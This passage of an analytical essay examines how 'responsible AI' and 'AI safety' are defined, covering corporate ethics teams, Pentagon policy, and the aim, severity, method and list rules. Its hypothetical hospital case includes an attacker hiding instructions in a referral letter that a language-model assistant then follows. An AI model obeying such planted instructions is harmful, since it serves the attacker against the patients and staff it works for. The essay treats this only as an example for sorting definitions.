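(Sage appears in two rows.) In this sample, the companies that said "responsible" were more likely to report doing something than those that said "ethics". This is weak evidence, because Accenture and McKinsey sell advice on responsible AI and so have a reason to publish material about it, and Sage's one step was a more diverse team. De Laat also had to rely on what companies chose to publish, and some may have done more than they reported. Still, using the word "ethics" did not prevent whatever was wrong with these companies' conduct.

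*Doing versus saying*, a study of large global firms, also found that most companies did little. Practices were scattered across companies, and only a fringe of them applied responsible AI extensively.

De Laat concludes that Google, Microsoft and IBM were not merely ethics-washing, because they had done serious research and given away the results. IBM's fairness toolkit, for instance, contained about ten techniques for reducing bias, and Google employees proposed "model cards", which state what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. He also thinks the companies' principles did not delay regulation. From mid-2018 Microsoft, IBM and Google said publicly that they would cooperate with regulation, and about ten companies endorsed it, mostly for high-risk uses only.

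His argument about regulation is weaker than his argument about tools, because we can't observe how quickly governments would have acted if companies had published no principles. A company may also endorse regulation to have a say in it, so one that asks for rules only on high-risk uses may still want fewer rules than governments would otherwise write.

He is more cautious about what happened inside the companies. They published their rules and procedures but not evaluations, so he could not tell whether an ethics committee had ever stopped a project. Most of what is known comes from incidents that leaked. Google had agreed to help the Pentagon analyse drone surveillance footage under a contract known as Project Maven, but cancelled its cooperation in mid-2018 after employees protested. That year it also published its AI principles. In February 2025, as Tollon and Vallor report, Google withdrew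 its promise not to develop AI for weapons or for applications likely to cause harm. This is probably the best evidence for the critics' view of self-regulation, because even if the promise was sincere in 2018, a company that writes its own rules can repeal them when they become expensive.

### The teams that companies dissolved

In December 2020, before the boom in chatbots, Google fired Timnit Gebru, one of the two researchers behind *Gender Shades* and co-leader of its ethical AI team. The immediate cause was a dispute over a paper she had co-written on the dangers of large language models, including their environmental impact. Google's executives said the paper fell short of the company's scholarly standards, while Gebru and her co-authors thought the company disliked its conclusions. Thousands of people protested, many of them Google employees. Google reorganised its responsible AI teams,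 and in February 2021 it fired the ethical AI team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had publicly defended Gebru.

Later cuts came as companies raced to sell generative AI (systems that produce text and images). Tollon and Vallor, relying on press reports, name four companies that disbanded or eliminated responsible AI teams: Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter (now X). Microsoft laid off its entire Ethics and Society team, according to reports from March 2023, but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. In November 2023, Meta broke up the responsible AI team it had set up in 2019 and moved most of the team's experts into the group that builds its generative AI products.

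Only some of these events count directly against the label. Microsoft disbanded its team with "ethics" in the name but kept its office with "responsible" in the name. That fits Tollon and Vallor's suspicion that companies are more comfortable with the word "responsible", but it is a poor example of companies abandoning responsible AI. As the last section noted, Microsoft still employs people with the term in their job titles.

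Meta's case is harder to judge. Specialists in the product group may learn about a problem months before a central team would. But they also answer to a manager with a launch date to meet, and it takes more nerve to tell your own manager to stop than to tell someone else's. Which effect is larger depends on whether anyone outside the product group can still delay a release, which is not clear from an organisation chart.

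The timing of the cuts may matter more to the critics' case than the details. Companies cut these teams while generative AI was bringing their products to far more people, when one would expect the teams to have had the most work. Tollon and Vallor think that the arrival of generative AI weakened the commercial incentives for responsible AI. If they are right, the companies' commitment to the principles always depended partly on those incentives, and someone who reads "responsible AI" on a company's website has reason to ask how strong they are now.

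### The quarrel over "responsible use"

The linguist Emily Bender was one of Gebru's co-authors on the disputed paper. In a newsletter that she publishes with the journalist Decca Muldowney and others, she rejects a position that many people find sensible, which is that AI does harm but that one can still use it responsibly. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, call this middle ground untenable. They say that when people defend it, some of the following tend to come up:

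- Defensiveness: people hear criticism of a system as an accusation that its users are bad people.
- Righteousness: people point to real needs, such as access to health advice, and take doubts about the tool for indifference to the need.
- Whataboutism: people who are asked about the impact of data centres reply that the critic eats meat or takes flights.
- Tone policing: people warn that strong statements will put others off, when it is they who are uncomfortable.
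- Wishcasting: people cite scientific successes from fields they don't know, usually on the strength of excited press coverage that lumps different technologies together.
- Exceptionalism: people say that the tools are dangerous for others, but that they themselves know how to use them with care.

Bender and Muldowney offer these as patterns they have noticed, "not every time, not everyone", and give no figures. Four of the six, from defensiveness to tone policing, are complaints about how people argue. Those complaints may be accurate, but a sound position can have touchy and self-righteous defenders. Many people also hold a middle position on cars or alcohol without contradicting themselves. The complaint about wishcasting is a fair warning against loose talk, though some scientific results come from the same kind of language model that chatbots use.

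Their best point is about exceptionalism, because it concerns whether careful use is possible. A user who says she checks every output and isn't losing any skills is relying on her own judgement to tell her that her judgement is intact. If months of letting a chatbot summarise legal cases have made a lawyer worse at reading them, she is also worse at noticing what the summaries leave out. She will feel as competent as before, so her confidence is weak evidence that she is safe.

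How far this argument applies depends on the task. If someone else can check the output, or if checking it doesn't require the skill in question, the user doesn't have to rely on her own judgment. Bender and Muldowney's example is optical character recognition, which turns a picture of a page into text. They consider it useful for research and journalism, and anyone can compare the text with the page. A programmer can run code against tests that a colleague wrote. The lawyer could check her work by having another lawyer read a sample of the same cases unaided. So the argument works against the claim "I am careful" when only the speaker's word supports it, but responsible use is still possible where there is an outside check.

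Bender and Muldowney also make an objection that careful use cannot answer. They say they are criticising the systems, the companies behind them and the governments that do those companies' bidding, not the personal ethics of users. A data centre uses the same electricity whether or not the user verifies the answer. Andrew Ng thinks "responsible" is a good word because it directs attention to the people who use the technology, but Bender and Muldowney think those are the wrong people to focus on. They say that users hear blame in criticism of the systems and then defend the systems, which is not quite the same as saying that the label blames users.

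Yet the advice at the end of Bender and Muldowney's essay sounds much like a strict version of responsible use. They suggest separating the different technologies that companies sell as "AI", so that people who like one don't have to defend the rest. They tell journalists to ask what a tool can do that older methods can't, whether the result is worth the ethical problems, and what evidence there is that the tool works. A company's responsible AI office could ask the same questions. But Bender and Muldowney expect the answer for chatbots to be no, and they suspect, with some reason, that the company's review would not allow that answer.

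### How the label became partisan in the United States

Bender and Muldowney complain that the language of responsibility is too kind to the industry, while American officials have lately objected that it hinders the industry or the army. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy chatbots that display partisan bias, and the order counts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of such bias (Michigan Public, 2025). According to Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*, the administration's AI plan also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

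None of these instructions names responsible AI, but they target subjects that usually come under it. The wording of official projects has also changed. When NIST first invited companies and researchers to join a consortium on AI safety, it listed "responsible AI" among the expertise it wanted. NIST has since dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and says the consortium focuses on measurement, standards, innovation, investment, security and "economically beneficial adoption", though it adds that much of the earlier work will continue.

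The Pentagon went further and gave the term a new meaning. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the department's earlier usage. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, added six "tenets" for putting them into practice in 2021, and drew up a plan with 64 lines of effort in 2022. Even then, it valued responsible AI partly because it expected soldiers to adopt systems sooner if they trusted them.

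On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a new AI strategy for what the administration now calls the Department of War (2026). One passage, headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", promises "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It also gives officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. Three days later Hegseth said in a speech, which appears in the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, that responsible AI now meant "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws", and that the days of "equitable AI" were gone. The department had included "equitable" among its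 own principles since 2020.

The change concerns more than diversity. Most people would call it responsible AI when a company forbids customers to use its model for certain kinds of weapon, but under Hegseth's definition that rule disqualifies the model. Under the old approach, the department was also meant to observe ethical as well as legal limits, while the new definition mentions only the law. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the strategy does not cancel the department's long-standing preference for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, so commanders may now read their obligations differently.

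The Pentagon has kept both the "responsible AI" label and the office named for it, but the work is understaffed and unfinished. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the hundreds of projects the Pentagon has under way. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most of the ten had taken at least first steps, and some projects were at an early stage.

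Hegseth's redefinition explains only part of this. The council that coordinates responsible AI across the department stopped meeting in late 2024, before the present administration took office, and did not meet again until August 2025. Staff told the auditors that other work had taken priority. The tenets came in a memo, which the official who directed the GAO's review distinguished from a binding instruction. Like the 24 companies, the Pentagon had written down principles without giving enough people the job of applying them.

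The term's partisan history makes it a worse choice for anyone who wants to talk to both American parties. It also weakens part of the case against the word. If companies picked "responsible" because it was bland, it did not stay bland. And if critics on one side hear an excuse for industry while officials on the other hear social justice, then each side is partly objecting to who has used the word.

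### Other histories of the word

Defenders of the term can say that the idea of responsibility for technology neither began with the companies nor belongs to them. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whose concerns included nuclear weapons, argued in the 1970s and 1980s that our responsibilities must grow with the scale and power of human action, until they include the natural world and future generations. Responsible Research and Innovation aimed to make researchers more reflective and to bring more people into decisions about new technology. A company that followed it would have to ask outsiders whether to build a product, early enough for their answer to affect the decision. Few of the corporate programmes that De Laat examined did anything close to this. None of the five largest companies with an ethics committee had a standing advisory panel of outsiders.

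Much of what companies have done under the name therefore fails the standards of the older tradition, which is a good reason to keep using the word. Campaigners can quote a company's own label and ask why its practice falls short, but they would lose that argument if they agreed to treat "responsible AI" as a trade name. The tradition is no reason to trust the corporate programmes themselves, however, since there is little sign that they grew out of it.

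Tollon and Vallor describe civil society organisations that do invoke responsible AI to demand accountability and redress for harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, for example, works to find out who is affected by AI and involve them. In 2021 it joined the AI Now Institute and another partner in evaluating the first laws and policies meant to hold public bodies to account for their algorithms. But some of the activists who first spoke of "AI ethics" have moved on to "algorithmic justice" and "data justice", which make it clearer that someone has been wronged. Campaigners who want redress might reasonably prefer those terms to "responsible", which Microsoft and the Pentagon also use.

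A more practical reply is to define the term by borrowing from fields that have worked on responsibility for longer. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) recommends international human rights as the list of things to check and the United Nations' guiding principles on business as the method. Under the UN principles, the severity of a risk depends on how many people it affects, how grave the harm is, and whether anyone can put it right afterwards. Allison-Hope and colleagues also want companies to assess risks continuously and spend substantial money on consulting the people concerned.

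An assessor who started from human rights would have quickly rejected the imaginary mulching company's system without needing the fairness audit. The system kills people, which is as grave as a harm can be and cannot be undone. This approach is less decisive where rights conflict, as when a program that catches terrorists also watches everybody else, but it does make the system's purpose part of the assessment.

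Four of the five people who wrote *Ten Insights* worked at Google when they contributed to it, and they describe their proposals as aspirational rather than as an account of what any company does. Under the UN principles, companies are supposed to respect human rights, but governments have the ultimate duty to protect those rights. Until a government makes such a framework binding, a company can drop it, as Google dropped its promise about weapons.

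## Four ways of defining AI safety

"AI safety" needs a definition as much as "responsible AI" does. People decide what the term covers in four ways: by the aim of the work, the severity of the harm, the method, or a list of topics in an official document. One person may use several of these rules at different times, but they lead to different conclusions about whether the term covers privacy, bias and much else that companies file under responsible AI.

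### The wording of the rules

*What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, gives the clearest statement of the aim rule, which they call the Safety Conception. They write that a research project "belongs to the field of AI safety just in case" its aim is to prevent or reduce "harms from AI systems' development and deployment". "Just in case" here means "if and only if", so any project without that aim is outside the field. Because the definition includes development, it covers harm that happens before there is a product, such as harm to the workers who process training data.

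Definitions based on severity limit AI safety, wholly or mainly, to catastrophes. The most carefully worded is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023). It covers research on "the most probable ways in which AI technology could cause an existential catastrophe", and on which kinds of research could make one less likely. An existential catastrophe is one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", as extinction would. Because the name includes "existential", the definition leaves room for other work to be called AI safety. However, as Krueger observed, many people drop the word and use "AI safety" as shorthand for the same thing.

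The severity rule can also apply to a system rather than to research, and then the bar for "safe" may be very low. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts an artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people can) as safe if its release brings "no more than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people". By that standard, a system certain to kill a million people would be safe. The threshold follows Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects that everyone will die by default and would count any survivors as a success.

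One definition counts work as AI safety to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI. Those methods come from the engineering tradition that grew up around aircraft, nuclear power and other dangerous technology. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this definition the Engineering Conception. They reconstruct it from writers who want AI safety to join safety engineering, and they point out that this proposal would be empty if the two fields shared only the aim of preventing harm. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", which describes a property of systems and doesn't give a rule for sorting research. He wants AI safety to build on the established methods and adapt them where necessary, but he doesn't go as far as the Engineering Conception.

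The list rule is the simplest, since safety is whatever a document lists. In J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the Japanese government's AI safety institute defines AI safety as a state in which "safety and fairness are maintained to reduce societal risks", and in which privacy, security and transparency are also in place. "Safety" is itself on the list, so a reader who doesn't already know what safety is can't learn it from this definition. The list quickly settles whether privacy is a safety matter, but only for readers who accept the document. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its table of contents has headings for loss of control and for society's ability to withstand failures, but none for fairness or privacy. The document is a research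 agenda rather than a definition, so the omission doesn't mean the contributors think bias is unrelated to safety.

### Acceptable risk

In safety science, a system can hurt people and still count as safe if the risk is acceptable. Engineers usually calculate risk by multiplying how likely a harm is by how severe it would be. If a fatal overdose counts as 10,000 times as bad as a bout of nausea, a program that causes nausea once in 100 prescriptions carries the same risk as one that kills a patient once in a million. This calculation doesn't determine whether either risk is acceptable. Habli treats that as a social question, acceptable to whom and given what else, and wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, such as regulators, to help answer it.

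Whether a system counts as safe can depend on what it is compared with. CASMI's *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from Northwestern University, sets out several things that "safe" might mean. A system might be safe if it harms nobody, if it does more good than harm, or if it does less harm than the system it replaces. A dosing program that harms some patients, but fewer than the doctors who used to do the job, fails the first of these standards and meets the last. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, recommends setting a separate threshold for each sector according to the harms likely there.

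Some critics of the industry dislike this flexibility. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that a system that causes harm is unsafe however well it performs. (AUC, the area under a curve, is a common score for how well a program tells two kinds of case apart.) Its practical point, that developers should not offer a high score as proof of safety, is better than its literal claim, which would make every useful drug unsafe. For instance, a more accurate program for recognising people gives whoever is watching them more opportunities to do harm.

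Safety science also limits which harms count. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) lists the traditional ones as harms to human health, property and the environment. International standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety equipment, use a similar definition. Severe psychological injury, such as trauma, counts, but lesser unhappiness traditionally has not. People now use "safety" much more broadly when they talk about AI, which Fearnley and Habli call concept creep.

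In the first version of his paper, Habli (2024) wrote that AI safety "should consider diverse kinds of harm, from social bias to physical accidents". In the published version, he says only that harms such as discrimination matter whether they belong to AI safety or to responsible AI, and that safety engineers should take them into account where they are causally relevant. It isn't clear from his definition alone whether a biased program is unsafe, because that depends on what counts as harm.

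### The argument for the aim rule

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many AI safety researchers would probably agree with the aim rule if asked, but that people in the field often speak and act as if it were false. They use the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a manifest concept, which people take themselves to be applying, and an operative concept, which actually determines how they sort cases. For example, researchers may say that AI safety is about preventing harm from AI, but still treat work on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal to it.

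Their evidence for this is uneven. They quote Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which defines the field by accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that it is "particularly concerned with existential risks". That phrase describes an emphasis, which is compatible with the aim rule. They also apply a remark by the researcher Richard Ngo about "AGI safety" to the whole field, though he may have meant one part of it. Other sources are clearer. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, write that practitioners are generally interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events.

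*Artificial Intelligence: Approaches to Safety* (D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines AI safety as a field that tries to mitigate the harms caused by AI systems. Its abstract names four research directions: giving AI human values, supervising systems more capable than their designers, understanding how models work inside, and corrigibility, which roughly means that a system lets people correct it. Bias and privacy are not among them. The survey concentrates on subjects where philosophers can contribute most, so these omissions don't imply that bias and privacy fall outside the field. Still, a reader would come away with a much narrower idea of AI safety than the definition implies.

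Harding and Kirk-Giannini find two concepts of AI safety in use and ask which would be better to have, a kind of inquiry philosophers call conceptual engineering. They say that a good concept should explain why the field's central research programmes belong together and help to reduce the harm that AI causes. They think a definition affects harm indirectly, through the decisions people make with it, such as which projects to fund and which experts to invite when a government wants advice.

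To compare how well the rules explain the field, they ask why it includes both philosophers who study whether any intelligent agent would have reason to seek power and programmers who write software that flags unusual inputs to a model. Under the aim rule, both groups belong because they want to prevent harm from AI. They argue that a severity rule does worse, since most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. A severity rule also separates problems that have a common cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because the text it learned from contained both. The method rule does poorly because the tools of engineering are a poor way to find out whether intelligent machines would seek power, a question central to the field.

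They then argue more generally that any narrower rule would separate connected research, and that any wider rule would admit projects unrelated to harm, leaving the collection with nothing to unify it.

The paper imagines three research communities, each defining AI safety by a different rule, and compares how well the rules serve to reduce harm. It leaves out definitions by list. Under the aim rule, funders rank projects only by how much harm they expect each to prevent, and governments consult people according to what they know about preventing harm. Under the severity rule, funders and governments do the same but consider only catastrophes from future systems. Under the method rule, funders consider only engineering projects and governments consult only engineers. The severity and method rules both exclude some good projects and advisers before anyone has weighed their merits.

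A severity rule would also reward people for how they describe their work. Two teams may run similar experiments on today's models, but only the team that says its results will carry over to dangerous future systems could call its work AI safety. The teams most likely to say so are those that already accept the severity rule. Companies may also benefit, since they can talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

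Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that research on catastrophe would lose out if it had to compete with all other work. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still rank first if it did more to prevent harm than other work, though they suspect that it would not. They recommend that both kinds of research appear in the same journals and conferences, and that AI companies not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

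### Where the argument is weak

The comparison of the three communities is partly true by arithmetic. Let *N* be the set of projects that a narrow rule admits and *W* the larger set that the aim rule admits, and let *H*(*S*) be the harm that funders prevent by paying for a selection *S*. With the same budget, the best selection from *W* can't do worse than the best selection from *N*, because everything in *N* is also in *W*:

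max { *H*(*S*) : *S* ⊆ *W* } ≥ max { *H*(*S*) : *S* ⊆ *N* }

But the inequality compares the best selections, and real funders have to guess. They probably guess better about harms they can count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that technical work is much easier to assess when the systems exist. In a community that admits everything, a project with measurable results next year may therefore win funding over a more valuable one about a danger that nobody has yet seen. A budget reserved for catastrophes would be a crude way to correct for that. Funders could also make the opposite mistake and overrate extinction because it is so gripping. Which mistake is bigger depends on how real funders behave, and the thought experiment can't show that because its funders simply follow expected harm reduction.

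The argument about explanation has a different problem, because a shared aim doesn't make a field. Electric shocks, coal smoke and unfair electricity prices are all harms from electricity, but we don't expect the people who study them to form a single field. In a footnote, Harding and Kirk-Giannini define a field as any "recognizably cohesive community of researchers" inquiring into a subject. The hostility that Scott Aaronson found between AI ethics and AI safety researchers suggests that they aren't such a community, so the field that the aim rule describes may not exist yet. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can fairly reply that they are describing the concept we ought to have, and that a common name would help to create the community. That may be so, but the claim about the name is a prediction about how researchers will behave.

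The aim rule also has the same fault as the severity rule, because both depend on how people describe their work. If two teams publish the same study of what goes on inside a language model, one hoping to prevent harm and the other merely curious, only the first is doing AI safety under this rule. In practice the rule will seldom exclude anyone, because the curious team can easily add a sentence about harm to its introduction. A company can just as easily relabel ordinary product improvements as safety research.

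Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case is weakest against the Future of Life Institute's definition. They say their argument applies to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. But having a speciality for heart disease does not harm patients with skin disease. Most of the damage they describe happens when one group holds the general name, and with it the general funding and the government's attention. A group that calls its subject "existential safety" has given up most of that advantage.

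### Replies, and a rival boundary

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Harding and Kirk-Giannini. Fearnley and Habli cite them among several authors who have defended a definition of safety, but decline to defend one themselves. The closest thing to an opposing case is a January 2025 draft by Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, written some months before Harding and Kirk-Giannini's paper. *Risk of What?* proposes extending safety beyond physical harm to psychological harm, but not to "systemic" harms such as entrenched discrimination or the erosion of democracy.

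Their reason is that safety engineers have no way of handling systemic harms. They illustrate what engineers can handle with a "bow-tie" diagram for a chatbot that produces toxic content. The toxic output goes in the knot. On the left are its causes, such as poor monitoring by the developers, and the measures that might block them, such as more adversarial testing. On the right are the consequences. The same diagram is hard to draw for the erosion of democracy, which happens over years and depends on politics, culture and the economy as well as on any program. No single output shows it, so an engineer would hardly know what to put in the knot.

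Fearnley and colleagues distinguish safe AI from ethical AI. Safe AI limits the risk of physical and psychological harm, while ethical AI also addresses social, moral, cultural, political and economic harms. This makes safety a part of ethics, the reverse of treating AI safety as the umbrella term.

Fearnley and colleagues give a good reason not to ask a safety engineer to certify that a system is free of injustice. Their argument is a weaker objection to the aim rule, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini never said that engineers should do all the work, and a sociologist might study discrimination without a bow-tie diagram. The boundary between safety and discrimination is also less firm than it looks. Fearnley and colleagues set a low threshold for psychological harm, which includes frustration, sadness and anger, although they add that a system is unsafe only if the risk of such harm is unacceptable.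 People denied care by a biased program will be angry and distressed, and Fearnley and colleagues accept that the victims of such failures probably suffer psychologically. Some of the discrimination they excluded therefore returns to their definition as psychological harm.

### What the aim rule leaves out

The aim rule is wide, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini list several kinds of work it doesn't cover, partly to show that it isn't trivial. The first is work on power and legitimacy, such as whether a government has the right to let a program decide who gets a benefit. That question would remain even if the program made no mistakes.

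People also value transparency for itself. An applicant whom a program turns down may be owed an explanation even if it prevents no further harm. Researchers on "algorithmic recourse" produce such explanations, for example by working out what would have had to be different about the application for the program to approve it. This may help the applicant challenge the decision, but it doesn't necessarily help anyone improve the program, so the research needn't aim at reducing harm.

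Accountability, too, falls partly outside the aim rule. Audits and reporting duties can prevent harm, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the main purpose of accountability is justice for people whom AI has already harmed. The rule also excludes work on how AI might help people flourish, for instance through new forms of political representation. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls this limitation a "floor without ceiling", because safety training specifies what a model must not do but not what doing well would involve. A model could obey every prohibition and still be of little use to its users. The paper adds that some such models do subtle harm over long use, and work on that harm would count as AI safety under the aim rule.

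In a footnote they give a more general definition. AI safety research assumes that some outcome is harmful and measurable, and looks for ways to prevent it. Work that questions these assumptions often falls outside the field. For example, work to narrow the gap between two groups' error rates is AI safety, but work that questions whether any such number could measure fairness may not be.

Much of responsible AI therefore falls outside AI safety even on this wide definition. Of the principles on Microsoft's list, reliability, privacy and security fit the definition well, and fairness mostly does, but transparency and accountability fit only so far as they prevent harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't claim that their definition makes responsible AI a branch of AI safety, and they allow one piece of work to belong to several fields.

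The line they draw is hard to maintain because they never define harm. Early in the paper they count the private concentration of power among the topics that clearly belong to AI safety, but later they exclude questions of power and legitimacy. These statements are consistent if concentrated power counts as a harm when it leaves people worse off, while the right to hold power is a separate matter. But that requires distinguishing between harming people and wronging them. If someone reads your diary, tells nobody and puts it back, you may be no worse off, but you have good reason to object. If harm includes such wrongs, then illegitimate power, unexplained decisions and unpunished injuries all become safety matters, and the rule excludes little except work on flourishing. If it doesn't, some privacy violations also fall outside AI safety.

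### One hospital, five faults

Suppose a hospital installs a language-model assistant that suggests doses and advises patients. It goes wrong in five ways. It recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, and a patient falls seriously ill. It shows one patient's records to another. An attacker hides instructions in a referral letter, and the assistant follows them. It gives worse advice to patients who speak little English. Its makers trained it on the hospital's records without asking the patients.

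Some of the rules sort research and others describe systems, so the table shows whether work to prevent the fault counts as AI safety under each rule. The list comes from J-AISI.

| Fault | Aim | Severity | Method | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a wrong dose | Yes | No | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable | Yes, as safety |
| Leaks records | Yes | No | Only if the leak injures someone | Yes, as privacy |
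| Obeys an attacker | Yes | Only if the same weakness could lead to catastrophe | Doubtful, since it is a security event | Yes, as security |
| Serves one group worse | Yes | No | Only if the worse advice injures patients | Yes, as fairness |
| Learned from records without consent | Yes, if lack of consent is a harm | No | No | Yes, as privacy |

A severity rule would exclude one hospital's mistakes as too small. If the same model gave the same wrong dose at thousands of hospitals on one day, many people would call that a catastrophe, but it would not threaten humanity's future. Research on the hijacked assistant has a better chance of qualifying, because a weakness that lets a letter hijack a hospital program might also let someone hijack a far more powerful system. The researcher would have to argue that the lesson carries over, which is the extra premise Harding and Kirk-Giannini complained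 about.

In the method column, the wrong dose is the standard case, but one overdose doesn't show that the assistant is unsafe. If it makes fewer serious errors than the staff did without it, the hospital and its patients may decide that the risk is acceptable. Worse advice for patients who speak little English counts as a safety problem if it leads them to take the wrong medicine, but probably not if they only wait longer for an answer. The method can also cover problems that don't appear in any single answer. Fearnley and colleagues mention a study of Dora, an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. If Dora handled all the easy cases, clinicians would be left with only the difficult ones and might burn out sooner. Safety engineers would traditionally have worried about this mainly because exhausted clinicians make mistakes,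 but Fearnley and colleagues want burnout to count as a harm in itself.

The hijacking is awkward because safety engineers classify harm by intent. Habli calls unintended harm an accident or incident, and malicious harm a security event. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* likewise defines safety by unintended harm when nobody is attacking the system. So the same fatal dose is a safety failure if the assistant recommends it by mistake, but a security failure if an attacker makes the assistant recommend it. The aim rule avoids this oddity because its wording doesn't require the harm to be unintended.

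J-AISI's list covers every fault, so it looks like the broadest of the four. A different list would give different results. The Singapore AISI document lists defences against hidden instructions as a research priority, so the hijacking would certainly qualify, but the unequal service and the missing consent have no obvious place in it.

The missing consent is the hardest case for the aim rule. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count data theft as a safety topic, giving the example of artists whose work went into training data without their agreement, so they would presumably say the same about patients. But if the records never leak and the training improves the assistant, a patient whose file the makers used may be healthier than she would otherwise have been. She can still complain that nobody asked her, and that complaint is about who had the right to decide, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini place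 outside AI safety.

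## How data governance, privacy, security, reliability and responsible AI are placed under AI safety

Some companies already use "AI safety" for most of what they used to call by other names. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, writes on its website that in business the phrase refers to systems that are "reliable, secure, and respect user privacy", and that this safety results from careful design and "rigorous data governance".

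The definition suits what Salesforce sells. On the same page, the company recommends placing a protective layer between the user and the model to remove personal details, encrypt data and stop the AI provider from keeping what users type. The page ends by inviting readers to talk to one of the company's experts. It shows how a vendor uses the phrase but is poor evidence of what the phrase should cover.

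There is still a case for including each item under AI safety, but the reasons differ. Bad data can cause harm, a leak of someone's records is itself a harm, and an attack is a way of causing harm. Reliability describes how consistently something works. Responsible AI is a broad label like AI safety, and often includes safety as one of its parts. An argument for placing one of these under AI safety may therefore not apply to the others.

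### Data governance and compliance

Data governance is included under AI safety because language models depend heavily on the data they learn from. *Building Trust*, by Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) of the software company Red Hat, describes them as "mostly data with some code". Programmers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to some lines of code and change them, but engineers can seldom correct a language model's wrong answer by editing one of its billions of numbers, so they have to pay attention to its training data. Red Hat's definition of AI safety therefore covers "data lifecycle practices" as well as the model and its software, none of which should cause unintentional harm to users, society or the environment.

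Suppose a company trains a maintenance assistant on repair logs from two factories, one recording pressure in bar and the other in pounds per square inch (psi). The assistant mixes up the units and tells a mechanic to fill a tank to 60 bar instead of 60 psi, more than fourteen times the right pressure. If the company has kept a record of where each log came from and what was done to it (its "lineage"), the engineers can find the factory and convert its figures, but without that record they may never discover the cause.

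Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* that the quality, lineage, integrity and truthfulness of data significantly affect how far a model can be trusted. They want auditors to track data throughout a system's life and to check more than data protection law requires. They wrote as experts of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that has since merged its work with the OECD's, and member governments did not have to approve the paper.

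On this argument, the only part of data governance that can come under AI safety is control over data that shapes what an AI system does. A shop's rule about how long it keeps invoices falls outside, because it is data governance whether or not the shop uses AI.

Compliance is less closely connected to safety. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk, and *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) summarises its requirements. A company must put a high-risk system, such as a program that sorts job applications, through a conformity assessment before selling it in Europe. The Act requires high-quality data, human oversight and cybersecurity, as well as documentation and records of the system's activity.

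Some of these demands change what happens to people. For example, an official who can overrule a program may stop a bad decision. Documentation does not itself make a program safer, since two identical programs will make the same mistakes even if only one is properly documented. It gives an inspector evidence for judging whether the program is safe, and preparing it may help the company find a fault to repair.

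Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a policy brief from Delft University of Technology, has a similar doubt about product safety standards, on which much of the Act's enforcement rests. Dobbe thinks such standards will never be sufficient, because they concentrate on technical measures while safety depends on where and how people use a system. Companies would like a single certificate for a general-purpose model, but the same model presents different dangers in a school and in a police station. Dobbe also cites a campaign group's finding that the technology industry dominates the European bodies that write the standards, though the point about context would hold even if the drafters were impartial.

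Vendors tend to blur the difference between being safe and being able to show it. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, says regulators and corporate buyers increasingly expect "documented safety practices as evidence of responsible AI adoption". *Building AI Governance by Design*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, calls AI safety "a cross-functional business challenge" because poor performance or security problems could bring lost revenue, penalties and reputational damage. These are all losses to the company. A company that counts only such losses can record a fine for missing paperwork and an injury to a customer as the same kind of risk, and the fine may be the larger loss.

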